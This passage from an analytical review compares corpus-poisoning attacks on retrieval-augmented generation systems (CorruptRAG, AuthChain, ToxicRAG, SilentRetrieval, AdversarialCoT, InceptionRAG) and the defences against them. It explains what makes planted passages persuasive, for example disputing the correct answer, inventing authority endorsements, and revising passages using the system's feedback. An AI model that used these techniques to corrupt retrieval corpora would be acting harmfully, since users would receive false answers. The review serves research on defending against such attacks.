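Results for individual configurations differ widely from these averages. In the regression with interactions, the strongest interaction for ASR was between question set and retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, followed by the three-way interaction between question set, retriever and depth, at 0.134. Greater depth often raised ASR with BM25, the retriever most exposed to passages that repeat the question's words. On HotpotQA, exposure was already near its maximum at the larger depths, so there was little left to gain.

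Adding a second database with a copy of the same clean text lowered the ASR only when the attacker could not write to it. In that case, the planted passage fell by an average of 1.69 places and the ASR dropped by 4.4 points. When the attacker poisoned both databases, the effects of adding the second database and poisoning it add up to a 1.8-point rise in ASR compared with a single poisoned database, and their effects on rank almost cancel. This roughly matches the share formula, because copying both the clean and the planted text leaves their proportions unchanged.

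The answering model still affected the attack success rate more than the number of databases did, and gpt-oss-120b was the easier of the two models to fool in all three arrangements. Chunk size and overlap made no consistent difference, though the experiment tried only two similar values of each.

The experiment covers a narrow range of retrieval depths, up to k = 5, the default that Zou and colleagues used. It uses a small, hand-picked set of questions, and the coefficients are published without confidence intervals, so the smaller coefficients could be noise.

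### Why greater depth can help or hurt an attack

Depth has two effects that work against each other. For a single planted passage,

ASR(k) = r(k) × g(k),

where r(k) is the chance that the retriever returns the passage in the top k, and g(k) is the chance that the model gives the target answer when it does. Raising k can't lower r, because the top ten passages include the top five. It usually lowers g, because the model has more genuine text to read. A larger k helps the attacker only if r grows by a larger factor than g shrinks.

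The question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* illustrates both effects. Suppose first that an attacker plants five passages naming Gandalf and that they rank in the top five. At k = 5 the model receives only those passages. At k = 20 it also receives 15 genuine ones, perhaps including the one that calls Sauron a villain. The planted passages reach the model at either depth, so retrieving more only dilutes them. This was the situation in *PoisonedRAG*, where recall was close to 1 once k exceeded N.

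Now suppose that the attacker plants only one passage and that it ranks seventh. At k = 5 the model doesn't receive it, so the attack fails. At k = 10 the model receives it with nine others, and if it would follow the planted passage 40% of the time in that setting, the attack has a 40% chance of success. At k = 20 there are 19 others instead of nine, and the chance might fall to 30%. For any one passage, the chance of success is zero until k reaches the passage's rank, then rises, and tends to decline as k increases further. The average over many questions can rise or fall with k, depending on how many planted passages rank just below the cutoff.

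Pereira and colleagues used depths of 2 to 5, where a passage ranked third or fourth can still be left out of the context. The higher average rank number at k = 5 fits this explanation, since the extra passages retrieved at greater depth are further down the list.

The two effects can almost exactly cancel, as they did in *MIRAGE*. The experimenters repeated the BioASQ tests at k = 10 and k = 20, still with one planted document, and did the same for several older attacks adapted to work without knowing the question. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials in which the retriever returned the document, the success rate in those trials, and the product of the two, which is the success rate over all questions.

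| Attack | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, fact-level | 75.7 × 78.3 → 59.3% | 85.9 × 68.1 → 58.5% | 95.1 × 62.8 → 59.7% |
| MIRAGE, document-level | 40.2 × 46.8 → 18.8% | 52.7 × 31.9 → 16.8% | 70.8 × 27.0 → 19.1% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, adapted | 69.6 × 56.3 → 39.2% | 84.3 × 46.1 → 38.9% | 93.0 × 43.1 → 40.1% |
| PARADOX | 38.8 × 64.9 → 25.2% | 56.0 × 55.0 → 30.8% | 69.8 × 42.7 → 29.8% |
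| Corpus poisoning | 66.0 × 37.6 → 24.8% | 83.2 × 27.4 → 22.8% | 92.1 × 23.2 → 21.4% |

The paper reports the middle figures and describes a general decline as k increases. But over all questions, the fact-level attack's success rate stayed between 58.5% and 59.7%, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 trials. An operator who quadrupled the context would have paid for the extra text without gaining any protection from this attack.

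PARADOX even became more successful at greater depth, because the retriever missed its document in 61% of trials at k = 5. The corpus poisoning attack, which concentrates on retrieval and has little persuasive content, lost a few points. At k = 20 the retriever returned the fact-level document in 95.1% of trials, so r could grow by only another 5% or so. Beyond that depth, dilution would probably outweigh any gain in retrieval. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the retriever returned the document in 99.7% of trials at k = 5, so a larger k could do little except dilute it.

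Retrieving more passages therefore helps mainly against attacks whose passages already rank near the top, and only if the added genuine text influences the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack with one planted passage had similar success rates from k = 5 to k = 30. On Natural Questions, the retriever had already returned that passage for 98% of questions, so retrieving it more often could not have offset much dilution. The extra passages must have had little influence on the model.

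## Attacks with a single planted passage

At k = 5, an attacker who plants one passage per question controls at most one of the five passages the model reads, and the other four are usually clean. The *PoisonedRAG* attack normally uses five planted passages, but it succeeds about half the time with one. Several newer attacks are designed to use only one passage and succeed considerably more often. They differ in what the attacker has to know and in what counts as one passage.

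### CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG with one passage each

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, CorruptRAG, on the full corpora for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with 100 questions from each and k = 5. The answering models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge scored each reply on whether it included the attacker's answer. One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as more natural prose. The earlier attacks in the comparison were also limited to one passage per question. Each range in the table covers the four models.

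| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 56–75% | 57–71% | 48–59% |
| Instruction to give the target answer | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
| Text tuned only for retrieval | 2–6% | 1–4% | 6–10% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

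CorruptRAG beats *PoisonedRAG* because its passage works more often once retrieved, not because it is retrieved more often. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the black-box *PoisonedRAG* passage for 99% of questions and the CorruptRAG passage for 98%. When the planted passage was retrieved, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded against GPT-4o mini on about 70% of questions and CorruptRAG on 99%.

Unlike a *PoisonedRAG* passage, a CorruptRAG passage disputes the correct answer as well as giving the target one. For the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, both passages would name Gandalf, but the CorruptRAG passage would also say that Sauron is the wrong answer. When the model then reads a clean passage about Sauron, it has already read a claim that such passages are wrong.

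The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is easy to find for most factual questions. An attacker who wrongly believed the answer was Saruman would dispute a claim that no clean passage makes, and would presumably do little better than with *PoisonedRAG*. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They removed individual keywords from the passage, which made little difference, but never removed the whole dispute.

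The order of the template's parts matters more than single words. Rearranging the same parts reduced success on Natural Questions from 97% to 78%, although the retriever returned the passage just as often. A single-passage success rate can therefore depend heavily on details of the text unrelated to the number of passages.

A passage that simply instructs the model to give the target answer also did better than *PoisonedRAG* in every case, and the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer to write it. But when GPT-4o mini screened the retrieved passages for explicit instructions, it caught 83% to 96% of these passages, and the attack's success rate fell to 5% or 6%. It caught at most 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, which contain claims rather than instructions.

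CorruptRAG passages include the target question, so rewording the question before retrieval weakens the attack somewhat. The template version's success rate fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 98% to 95% on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO it fell from 92% to 74%, mainly because the retriever returned the passage for 82% of questions instead of 95%.

### AuthChain, which doesn't use the correct answer

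An attacker can also do well with one passage without knowing the correct answer. *One Shot Dominance* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025) describes an attack called AuthChain that uses only the question and the target answer. GPT-4 writes a passage that covers every element of the question without copying the question itself, links those elements to the target answer, and adds an apparent endorsement from an authority.

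The experiment used the same 100 questions per dataset as *PoisonedRAG*, the full corpora, k = 5 and substring matching. The six answering models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek V3. AuthChain's success rates ranged from 74% to 90%, averaging 77.8% on Natural Questions, 87.0% on HotpotQA and 81.5% on MS MARCO. The success rates of *PoisonedRAG* with one passage ranged from 25% to 69%.

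The CorruptRAG experiments also used GPT-4o, so comparing them with AuthChain's gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to know the correct answer. CorruptRAG's template version succeeded on 89%, 84% and 85% of the targets from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, compared with 81%, 88% and 84% for AuthChain. Only the gap on Natural Questions is noticeable, and the scoring rules differ. With GPT-3.5, the gap is wider on Natural Questions (90% compared with 74%) and MS MARCO (87% compared with 74%). Knowing the answer seems to help against some models, but it isn't necessary.

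*One Shot Dominance* also planted the two parts of the passage separately. The part with the endorsement reached the top five for only 65% of the Natural Questions targets, yet it succeeded on 48% to 61% of all targets. It was evidently persuasive when retrieved, and in the full passage the other part helped it get retrieved more often.

A further test added the endorsements while keeping the number of false documents the same, so any increase in false answers came entirely from the wording. It used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. The false documents were genuine ones with the correct answer replaced. When half the documents were false, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time without the endorsements and 55.5% with them. When a quarter were false, the rate rose from 2.5% to 46.1%.

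Paraphrasing the question never lowered AuthChain's success rate by more than 6 points across the six models and three datasets. Earlier conversation on the same subject had a larger effect. After three rounds of related dialogue, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. *PoisonedRAG*'s rate fell further, to between 16% and 27%. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the dialogue may supply evidence for the right answer. Most other published rates are for questions asked with no prior conversation, so they may overstate the risk during a long chat.

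An operator can also make a single planted passage much less effective, without detecting it, by changing how the system uses the passages it retrieves. InstructRAG has the model base its answer on a rationale drawn from the documents, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. AuthChain succeeded on 25% to 60% of targets against InstructRAG and 11% to 52% against AstuteRAG.

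### ToxicRAG and a rerun of the earlier attacks

*ToxicRAG* presents the target answer as a recent change to an accepted fact. A language model supplies the reference answer that the passage contradicts, so the attacker doesn't have to look up the correct answer. The model's answer could be wrong, however.

At k = 5, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets for Natural Questions, 74% to 80% for HotpotQA and 61% to 63% for MS MARCO. Four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters generated the answers, and the scoring rule was stricter than Zhang and colleagues'. The corpora were small samples, and the one for HotpotQA had 200 clean passages and 100 planted ones.

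Perhaps the more useful part of the experiment is its rerun of the other attacks, each with one passage per question:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

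CorruptRAG's template version did far worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where it did about as well as the rewritten version. The small corpus probably doesn't explain the difference. On Natural Questions, the template attack's passages filled 45% of the context, and most of them had been planted for other questions. This helped the attack by leaving less room for true text that could contradict it. The stricter scoring rule, the different models or some detail of the reimplementation must have outweighed that advantage.

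AuthChain's rates on Natural Questions are close to those in its original paper, but its rates on the other two datasets are much lower. The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset, since AuthChain beat the rewritten CorruptRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but lost to it with three of the four models on MS MARCO.

*ToxicRAG* repeated its main set-up, with the same model, retriever and k, in a later test of different retrievers. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS MARCO. The drop on Natural Questions is probably too large to be explained by the choice of 100 questions. In the first test, the attack led the strongest rival on the same model by only 5, 11 and 4 points, so its ranking as the best attack is doubtful.

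### An attacker with access to the retriever

Qian's SilentRetrieval needs more access than the other attacks. The attacker must have the retriever's parameters. The attacker must also be able to search the corpus, because the attack starts from the top-ranked clean passage for the question. It tunes that passage for retrieval, then adds a sentence that supports the target answer.

The SilentRetrieval attack achieved the judged success rates given earlier, 57.5% on Natural Questions and 54.8% on MS MARCO, with Llama-2-7B as the answering model. Across four answering models, its rate on Natural Questions ranged from 48.6% to 57.5%.

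These rates are well below those for CorruptRAG and AuthChain, although the attacker knows more. One reason is that SilentRetrieval's passages are retrieved less often. They reached the top ten for 84.6% of the Natural Questions queries, while CorruptRAG's passages, which include the question, reached the top five for 98%. The attacker's access is also less useful if he guesses the retriever wrongly. On average, 64.7% of the passages reached the top ten with retrievers they weren't tuned for.

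Qian's own comparison also includes a more successful attack than SilentRetrieval. Joint-GCG, which tunes the text to the retriever and the answering model together, reached 62.8%, 5 points higher. But its text is so unnatural that a simple filter could remove it, whereas SilentRetrieval's passages are nearly as fluent as ordinary ones. In a small review exercise, people judged 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages likely to survive moderation, compared with 12% for an older attack that produces disfluent text. An attacker might well accept the lower success rate for passages that are harder to detect.

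### Reasoning models and feedback

Song, Liu and colleagues (*AdversarialCoT*, SIGIR 2026) attacked reasoning models with a single passage that imitates the target model's style of reasoning and argues for the target answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 on 100 questions from each of the three datasets, with k = 5, and checked every final answer by hand.

The attacker in this experiment can submit the question and see the system's reasoning, its answer and the passages it retrieved. If the attack fails, a language model revises the passage and tries again, for up to three rounds. The table shows the success rates before and after the revisions.

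| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28%, then 66% | 39%, then 75% | 35%, then 67% |
| Qwen3 | 34%, then 74% | 47%, then 80% | 40%, then 71% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21%, then 52% | 39%, then 71% | 29%, then 59% |

The overall rate of 59% for GLM-4.5 on MS MARCO may be a mistake. Song and colleagues define the overall rate as the retrieval rate times the success rate after retrieval. They give these as 92% and 56.5%, which multiply to 52%.

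Without feedback, the passages were less successful than most other single-passage attacks, and feedback roughly doubled their success. Most of the gain came from the passages being more persuasive once retrieved. For Qwen3 on Natural Questions, the retrieval rate rose only from 88% to 95%, while the success rate after retrieval doubled from 38.6% to 77.9%.

Song and colleagues also compared a standard 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. An attack that orders the model to ignore the rest of the context succeeded 65% of the time on the standard model and 32% on the reasoning model. The success rate of *PoisonedRAG*, which uses plausible false claims instead, fell only from 58% to 51%, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions.

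The revised attack reached 72% on the standard model and 74% on the reasoning one, but it was the only attack revised using feedback. Its first version scored 53% and 56%, about the same as *PoisonedRAG*. Song and colleagues leave comparable revisions of the other attacks to future work, so it isn't clear that imitating a model's reasoning explains the revised attack's higher success rates. Revising a *PoisonedRAG* passage three times might help as much.

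### What counts as one passage

In all of these experiments, "one" means one passage per target question, not counting earlier drafts. An attacker using Song and colleagues' method has only one passage in the corpus at a time but may have to replace it three times, and each replacement is another chance for someone to notice.

*InceptionRAG* uses two passages. One links the target answer to a different but similar subject, and the other claims that this subject and the one in the question have the same answer. The model has to combine the two to reach this false answer, so neither passage would meet the generation condition if tested alone.

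The main results use one such pair at k = 10 and correctly give the number of planted passages as N = 2. In a later test of different passage counts, N = 1 means one complete pair, so the success rates at that setting, above 91% on Natural Questions and 92% on HotpotQA, are for two passages. The highest setting, N = 5, can mean five pairs, or ten passages, enough to fill the whole context.

When an attack needs a pair of passages, average recall can also overstate how often it could work. On MS MARCO, the retriever returned both passages for 95% of questions, one for 3% and neither for 2%. Average recall was therefore 96.5%, but the attack could have worked as intended on only 95% of the questions.

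The pair also depends on access to the system. The attacker may query it up to 25 times per question to adjust a short addition to each passage, although successful attacks needed only 1.6 to 4.1 queries on average. Without adjustments for individual questions, the success rate fell from 80–90% to 22–65%.

A single document can also become several passages. *ToxicRAG* defines a document as one retrievable unit, but its documents can be up to 220 words long, and a system that uses 100-word blocks could split one into three passages. For the question about *The Lord of the Rings*, the first passage might contain the statement that people have long considered Sauron the villain, while the claim about Gandalf appears only in the last. If the retriever returned the first passage without the last, the planted text would support the right answer.

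Splitting could also help an attacker, because a long document that repeats the false claim in every block could take several of the k places after a single upload. A system with 512-token blocks, the smaller size that Pereira and colleagues tested, would probably keep a 220-word document whole. None of these single-passage experiments varies how the system splits a planted document, so their results apply to passages, not to uploads or edited pages.

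### How much depends on the attack, the model and the scoring rule

In every set-up in the table, the attacker knows the target question and chooses the target answer, so the last column lists only what else the attacker uses.

| Experiment | Corpora | Answering models | k | Scoring | Success rate | What else the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three full corpora | Four OpenAI models | 5 | Judge of inclusion | 84–98% | The correct answer |
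| *One Shot Dominance* | Three full corpora | Six, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek V3 | 5 | Substring | 74–90% | Nothing |
| *ToxicRAG* | Samples of about 115 to 9,139 clean passages | Four small open models | 5 | Endorsement, with a different answer before the attack | 61–91% | A reference answer from a language model |
| Qian | 361,000 and 8.8 million passages | Llama-2-7B | 5 | Judge of endorsement | 55–58% | The retriever's parameters and a clean passage |
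| Song and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | Three reasoning models | 5 | Human reading | 52–80% | Up to three rounds of feedback from the system |
| *InceptionRAG* (two passages) | Three full corpora | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5, Grok 4 Fast | 10 | Target answer or a listed paraphrase | 80–90% | Up to 25 queries to the system |

The success rates in this table can't be ranked because almost everything else differs between rows. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, so each row of the next table changes one factor and holds the rest as constant as the experiment allows.

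| What changed | What stayed the same | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: PoisonedRAG to CorruptRAG template | GPT-4o, Natural Questions, judge of inclusion | 52% to 89% | +37 |
| Attack: PoisonedRAG to AuthChain | GPT-4o, Natural Questions, substring | 44% to 81% | +37 |
| Attack: PoisonedRAG to SilentRetrieval | Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions, judge of endorsement | 48% to 58% | +9 |
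| Feedback: none to three rounds | Qwen3, Natural Questions, human reading | 34% to 74% | +40 |
| Model: GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions, judge of inclusion | 52% to 69% | +17 |
| Model: GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | CorruptRAG template, Natural Questions, judge of inclusion | 89% to 97% | +8 |
| Scoring: substring to human reading | PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO, GPT-4o mini | 58% to 73% | +15 |
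| Scoring: substring to human reading | CorruptRAG template, MS MARCO, GPT-4o mini | 89% to 92% | +3 |
| Scoring: substring to judge of endorsement | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 64% to 48% | −16 |
| Nothing intended | ToxicRAG, Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 88% to 71% | −17 |

The wording of the planted passage can affect an attack's success rate more than the model or the scoring rule. Two separate research groups measured a 37-point gain for GPT-4o when a CorruptRAG or AuthChain passage replaced a *PoisonedRAG* passage. Changing the model or scoring rule moved *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate by 15 to 17 points, and CorruptRAG's by much less because it was already close to 100%. A 10-point difference between attacks in separate papers could easily come from the models or the scoring.

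Substring matching is unreliable for scoring single-passage attacks, and the scoring rows disagree on whether it overstates or understates their success. In Qian's experiment, it overstated *PoisonedRAG*'s success with a single passage, as one would expect when a model reads true and false text together. In Zhang and colleagues' check, it understated the attack's success by 15 points. MS MARCO answers are often phrases that a reply can reword, which would explain some missed successes, but Qian found overstatement on MS MARCO too. The two also used different standards, since Zhang and colleagues checked whether the reply was consistent with the target answer, while Qian's judge checked whether the reply genuinely endorsed it.

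Whether one passage is enough depends on the success rate the attacker wants. One *PoisonedRAG* passage reached 50% in all 12 of Zhang and colleagues' combinations of model and corpus, and in 12 of the 18 in *One Shot Dominance*. One CorruptRAG passage reached 75% in all 24 combinations of version, model and corpus, and 90% in 16 of them. One AuthChain passage reached 75% in 16 of 18 combinations, but 90% in only one. All of these results are for k = 5 and depend on each experiment's own scoring rule.

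### Which results other researchers have checked

*PoisonedRAG* with one passage has the best independent support. On Natural Questions, its success rate was 52% to 69% for Zhang and colleagues, 44% to 67% in *One Shot Dominance*, 48% for Qian and 64% in the replication with Llama-3-8B. The rate was also 48% when Zou and colleagues put one planted passage among four others. Only the *ToxicRAG* rerun had a clearly lower rate, at 30% to 46%. Four of these groups used the attack as a baseline for their own and had little incentive to make it perform well, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

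The newer attacks have had much less outside testing. *ToxicRAG* is a preprint, and its success rates come only from the attack's designers. The papers on AuthChain, SilentRetrieval, *AdversarialCoT* and *InceptionRAG* have passed peer review, and SACMAT accepted the CorruptRAG paper for 2026, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. In the comparisons covered here, outside researchers reran only two of these six attacks, CorruptRAG and AuthChain, and both reruns are in the *ToxicRAG* preprint. Qian left CorruptRAG and several other recent attacks out of his comparison because of code availability.

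## Whether planted passages must outnumber genuine evidence

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG because, they claim, earlier attacks such as *PoisonedRAG* work only when the planted passages among the k retrieved outnumber those that give the correct answer. If that were true, the number of passages an attacker must plant would depend on how well the corpus covers the subject. An attacker might need one for an obscure question and five or six for a well-documented one, and would have to guess the number without seeing the corpus.

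### Three kinds of majority

Suppose that the context contains m planted passages and c clean passages with the correct answer. The planted passages could be in the majority in three different senses:

- They are a majority of the retrieved passages if m > k/2. At k = 5, that takes three.
- They are a majority of the answer-bearing passages if m > c. Passages that don't answer the question are left out of the count.
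- They have a majority of the persuasive weight if m × w > c, where w is the number of correct passages that one planted passage can offset.

Zhang and colleagues' claim is about answer-bearing passages. The same claim about all retrieved passages would be clearly false, since *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when about a tenth of the context was planted.

The persuasive-weight condition can also include what the model learned in training. If b is how strongly that knowledge favours the correct answer, measured in passages, the condition becomes m × w > c + b. This version is hard to test, because anyone can explain a successful attack by claiming that the planted text had more weight. It is useful only if an experiment changes the wording while holding the numbers of passages fixed, or changes the numbers while holding the wording fixed.

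### How many correct passages the retriever returns

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 Natural Questions queries through a system with no planted passages and had GPT-4o mini judge which of the top five passages were relevant. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which has the same first author, reports a similar count for its own questions. For most of them, the system retrieved only one text with the correct answer.

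Both counts describe the context before an attack. A planted passage takes one of the five places, so it may displace a correct passage that ranked fifth. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every relevant passage implies the correct answer. A passage can be relevant without containing the answer, so their count may overstate how many passages support it.

One planted passage at k = 5 shares the context with four clean passages, but often only one or two of them contradict it, and sometimes none do.

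| Correct passages in the context | Planted share of retrieved passages | Planted share of answer-bearing passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |

In the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, one planted passage might name Gandalf. If the other four passages are about Tolkien's publishers and the filming locations, Gandalf is the only answer in the context. The model can give that answer, decline to answer, or ignore its instructions and rely on memory. If two of the four name Sauron, they outnumber the planted passage two to one. If all four name Sauron, every other passage contradicts the planted one.

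The planted passage makes up 20% of the context in every case, so reporting only the poison share would not distinguish these cases.

### Whether a single passage can win from a minority

An attacker doesn't need to plant a majority of the retrieved passages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a single black-box *PoisonedRAG* passage succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions targets.

One planted passage outnumbers the passages containing the correct answer only when the context has no such passages. Zhang and colleagues' count doesn't show how often that happens, because "fewer than three" includes zero. But if most questions have exactly one correct passage, as in the benchmark, fewer than 50% have none. The attack succeeded on 69% of questions with GPT-4o mini, so it must have succeeded without outnumbering the correct passages on at least 19% of questions (69% − 50%).

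This estimate assumes that the two sets of questions are similar, and some of the 19% could be ties between one planted passage and one genuine passage. Zhang and colleagues' next experiment gives more direct evidence because it adds correct passages for every question.

### Adding correct passages

In a defence they call correct knowledge expansion, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, then added them to the corpus. The attacker still planted one passage per question, and GPT-4o mini also answered the questions. The table shows the attack's success rates before and after the texts were added.

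| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% to 14% | 83% to 1% | 69% to 17% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 97% to 80% | 98% to 74% | 92% to 72% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% to 81% | 97% to 74% | 96% to 77% |

The paper's main text reports that the defence reduced the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* to 1%, but doesn't name the dataset. That figure is for HotpotQA. The tables give 14% for Natural Questions and 17% for MS MARCO.

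According to the appendix, the system with the added texts retrieved ten passages, but the rates in the "before" column are identical to those from the main experiments, where k was 5. The comparison therefore seems to change both the texts available and the number of passages retrieved. This probably matters little for CorruptRAG, whose success rates were similar from k = 5 to k = 30, but the five extra passages may account for some of the drop for PoisonedRAG.

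The larger k rules out failed retrieval as the explanation. At k = 5, the retriever had returned the *PoisonedRAG* passage for 97% to 100% of questions. Five new texts could push that passage down to tenth place at most, which is still within the top ten. Texts added for other questions could push it further, but they would rarely match this one. The model must therefore nearly always have received the planted passage and given another answer.

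One planted passage changed the answer on 1% to 17% of questions with *PoisonedRAG* and on 72% to 81% with CorruptRAG. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the retriever also returned all five added texts. If it did, there were at least five correct passages for the one planted passage, and the persuasive weight w was above five for roughly three-quarters of questions with CorruptRAG, but seldom with *PoisonedRAG*.

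Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore holds as a general tendency but not as a strict rule. *PoisonedRAG* can succeed when its planted passages are outnumbered, but it rarely does against five correct passages. CorruptRAG depends much less on numbers, probably because its passage also disputes the correct answer.

### More planted passages against more correct ones

The benchmark included a similar test with five planted passages per question and k fixed at 5. The test enlarged each corpus twice, first with a medium and then with a large number of correct-answer texts. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of planted passages in the context, which is five times the published F1.

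| Question set and attack | Original corpus | Medium addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG black-box | 62%, 4.8 | 11%, 2.4 | 3%, 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG rewritten | 88%, 4.8 | 50%, 2.0 | 20%, 0.9 |
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG black-box | 81%, 5.0 | 20%, 2.5 | 5%, 0.9 |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG rewritten | 99%, 5.0 | 47%, 1.8 | 12%, 0.7 |
| MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG black-box | 81%, 4.7 | 30%, 2.9 | 8%, 1.4 |
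| MS MARCO, CorruptRAG rewritten | 96%, 4.8 | 66%, 3.5 | 44%, 2.4 |

Here the correct texts displaced some planted ones from the context as well as contradicting them, so the drop combines a retrieval effect with a generation effect. The template version of CorruptRAG is the extreme case. On Natural Questions, its success rate fell from 89% to 14% with the medium addition, but the context then held only about 0.35 planted passages per question. This means at most about 35% of questions had any planted passage, and the attack worked on at least about 40% of those. It failed mostly because the retriever ranked the correct texts higher.

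The *PoisonedRAG* result for the medium addition shows why the kind of majority matters. The context held 2.4 planted passages on average, or 48%, and the attack succeeded on 11% of questions. When Zou and colleagues gave a model two planted passages out of five, or 40%, the success rate was 76%.

The likely reason is that the other retrieved passages differed. Zou and colleagues used ordinary clean passages, many of which probably didn't contain the answer. In the enlarged corpus, most of the other passages were written to support the correct answer. There, the planted passages made up a similar share of the context but a much smaller share of the passages that gave an answer. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring rules differ, and the benchmark's attack reached only 62% even in the original corpus. The average of 2.4 also doesn't show how the planted passages were distributed,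 and some questions may have had five while others had none.

The wording of the planted passages also mattered. With the medium addition to Natural Questions, the rewritten CorruptRAG attack had fewer passages in the context than *PoisonedRAG* (2.0 against 2.4) but succeeded more than four times as often. The benchmark included only questions for which the system didn't give the target answer without an attack, so few of these successes can be accidental.

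The results of varying k, the number of passages retrieved, are consistent with planted passages competing with other passages that contain an answer. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks stayed highly effective as k rose, which the benchmark paper attributes to the extra passages being mostly irrelevant. In the enlarged corpora, a larger k brought in more planted passages and more correct ones, and most attacks did no better. The exceptions were both versions of CorruptRAG, which improved with a larger k after the medium addition. An operator therefore gains little by retrieving more text that doesn't answer the question.

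### How models weigh conflicting passages

Attack experiments change the wording, number and position of the planted passages at the same time. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested some of these factors separately, using ordinary web pages that disagree. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each comes with about nine passages, split almost evenly between the two answers. The four main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and a version of Gemini 2.5.

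When the models read all the passages for a question, their answers agreed with the majority 68% to 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Either the count influenced the models or they already agreed with the majority, but which of the two is unclear from this figure. Across the whole dataset, the passages changed a model's answer on only 10% to 22% of questions.

A second experiment gave the models only passages that opposed their initial answers, which resembles an attack where no clean passage contains the correct answer. Naphade added the passages one at a time, up to ten, for a sample of 200 questions. In one condition the passages came from different pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and, in brackets, the average number of passages needed when it did.

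| Model | Different passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% (1.52) | 76.5% (2.01) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% (1.44) | 75.6% (2.24) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% (1.27) | 69.8% (1.67) |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% (1.34) | 73.7% (1.95) |

When a model changed its answer, one or two passages were usually enough. But with different passages, about a third of the answers never changed, even though everything in the context opposed them. For those questions, the model's own belief (b in the formula above) outweighed all the supplied text. These questions are contested, and a model's answers may be harder to change on settled facts, so the thresholds could be higher for the questions in attack experiments.

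Naphade concludes that repetition can persuade a model more than independent evidence, which would help an attacker who plants five versions of one claim. The result is less clear than it seems because GroupQA has fewer than five passages per side on average, while a language model can generate unlimited paraphrases. The different passages may often have run out before the model changed its answer. Over the first one or two passages, different ones persuaded the model more than paraphrases did.

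Repetition also had less effect in a further test, where the models started with one passage for each answer and then received more for one side. They changed their answers much less often and needed more passages to do so. For Llama 3.1 70B, additional paraphrases soon stopped adding to the effect, while different passages kept more of their effect. In some tests on smaller models, paraphrases still had a stronger effect than different passages. A single genuine passage may therefore protect against an attack more than its share of the context suggests, at least with a large model.

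Passage order had only a small effect. With one passage on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting it came first. Planted passages that repeat the question usually rank near the top, so a system that presents passages in rank order may give them a slight advantage. This effect is too small to explain why one planted passage would outweigh four correct ones.

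**Model size.** Larger models moved less in response to the passages. Naphade measured the average shift in the probability of "yes" for ten Llama and Qwen models and fitted the curve

shift = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097.

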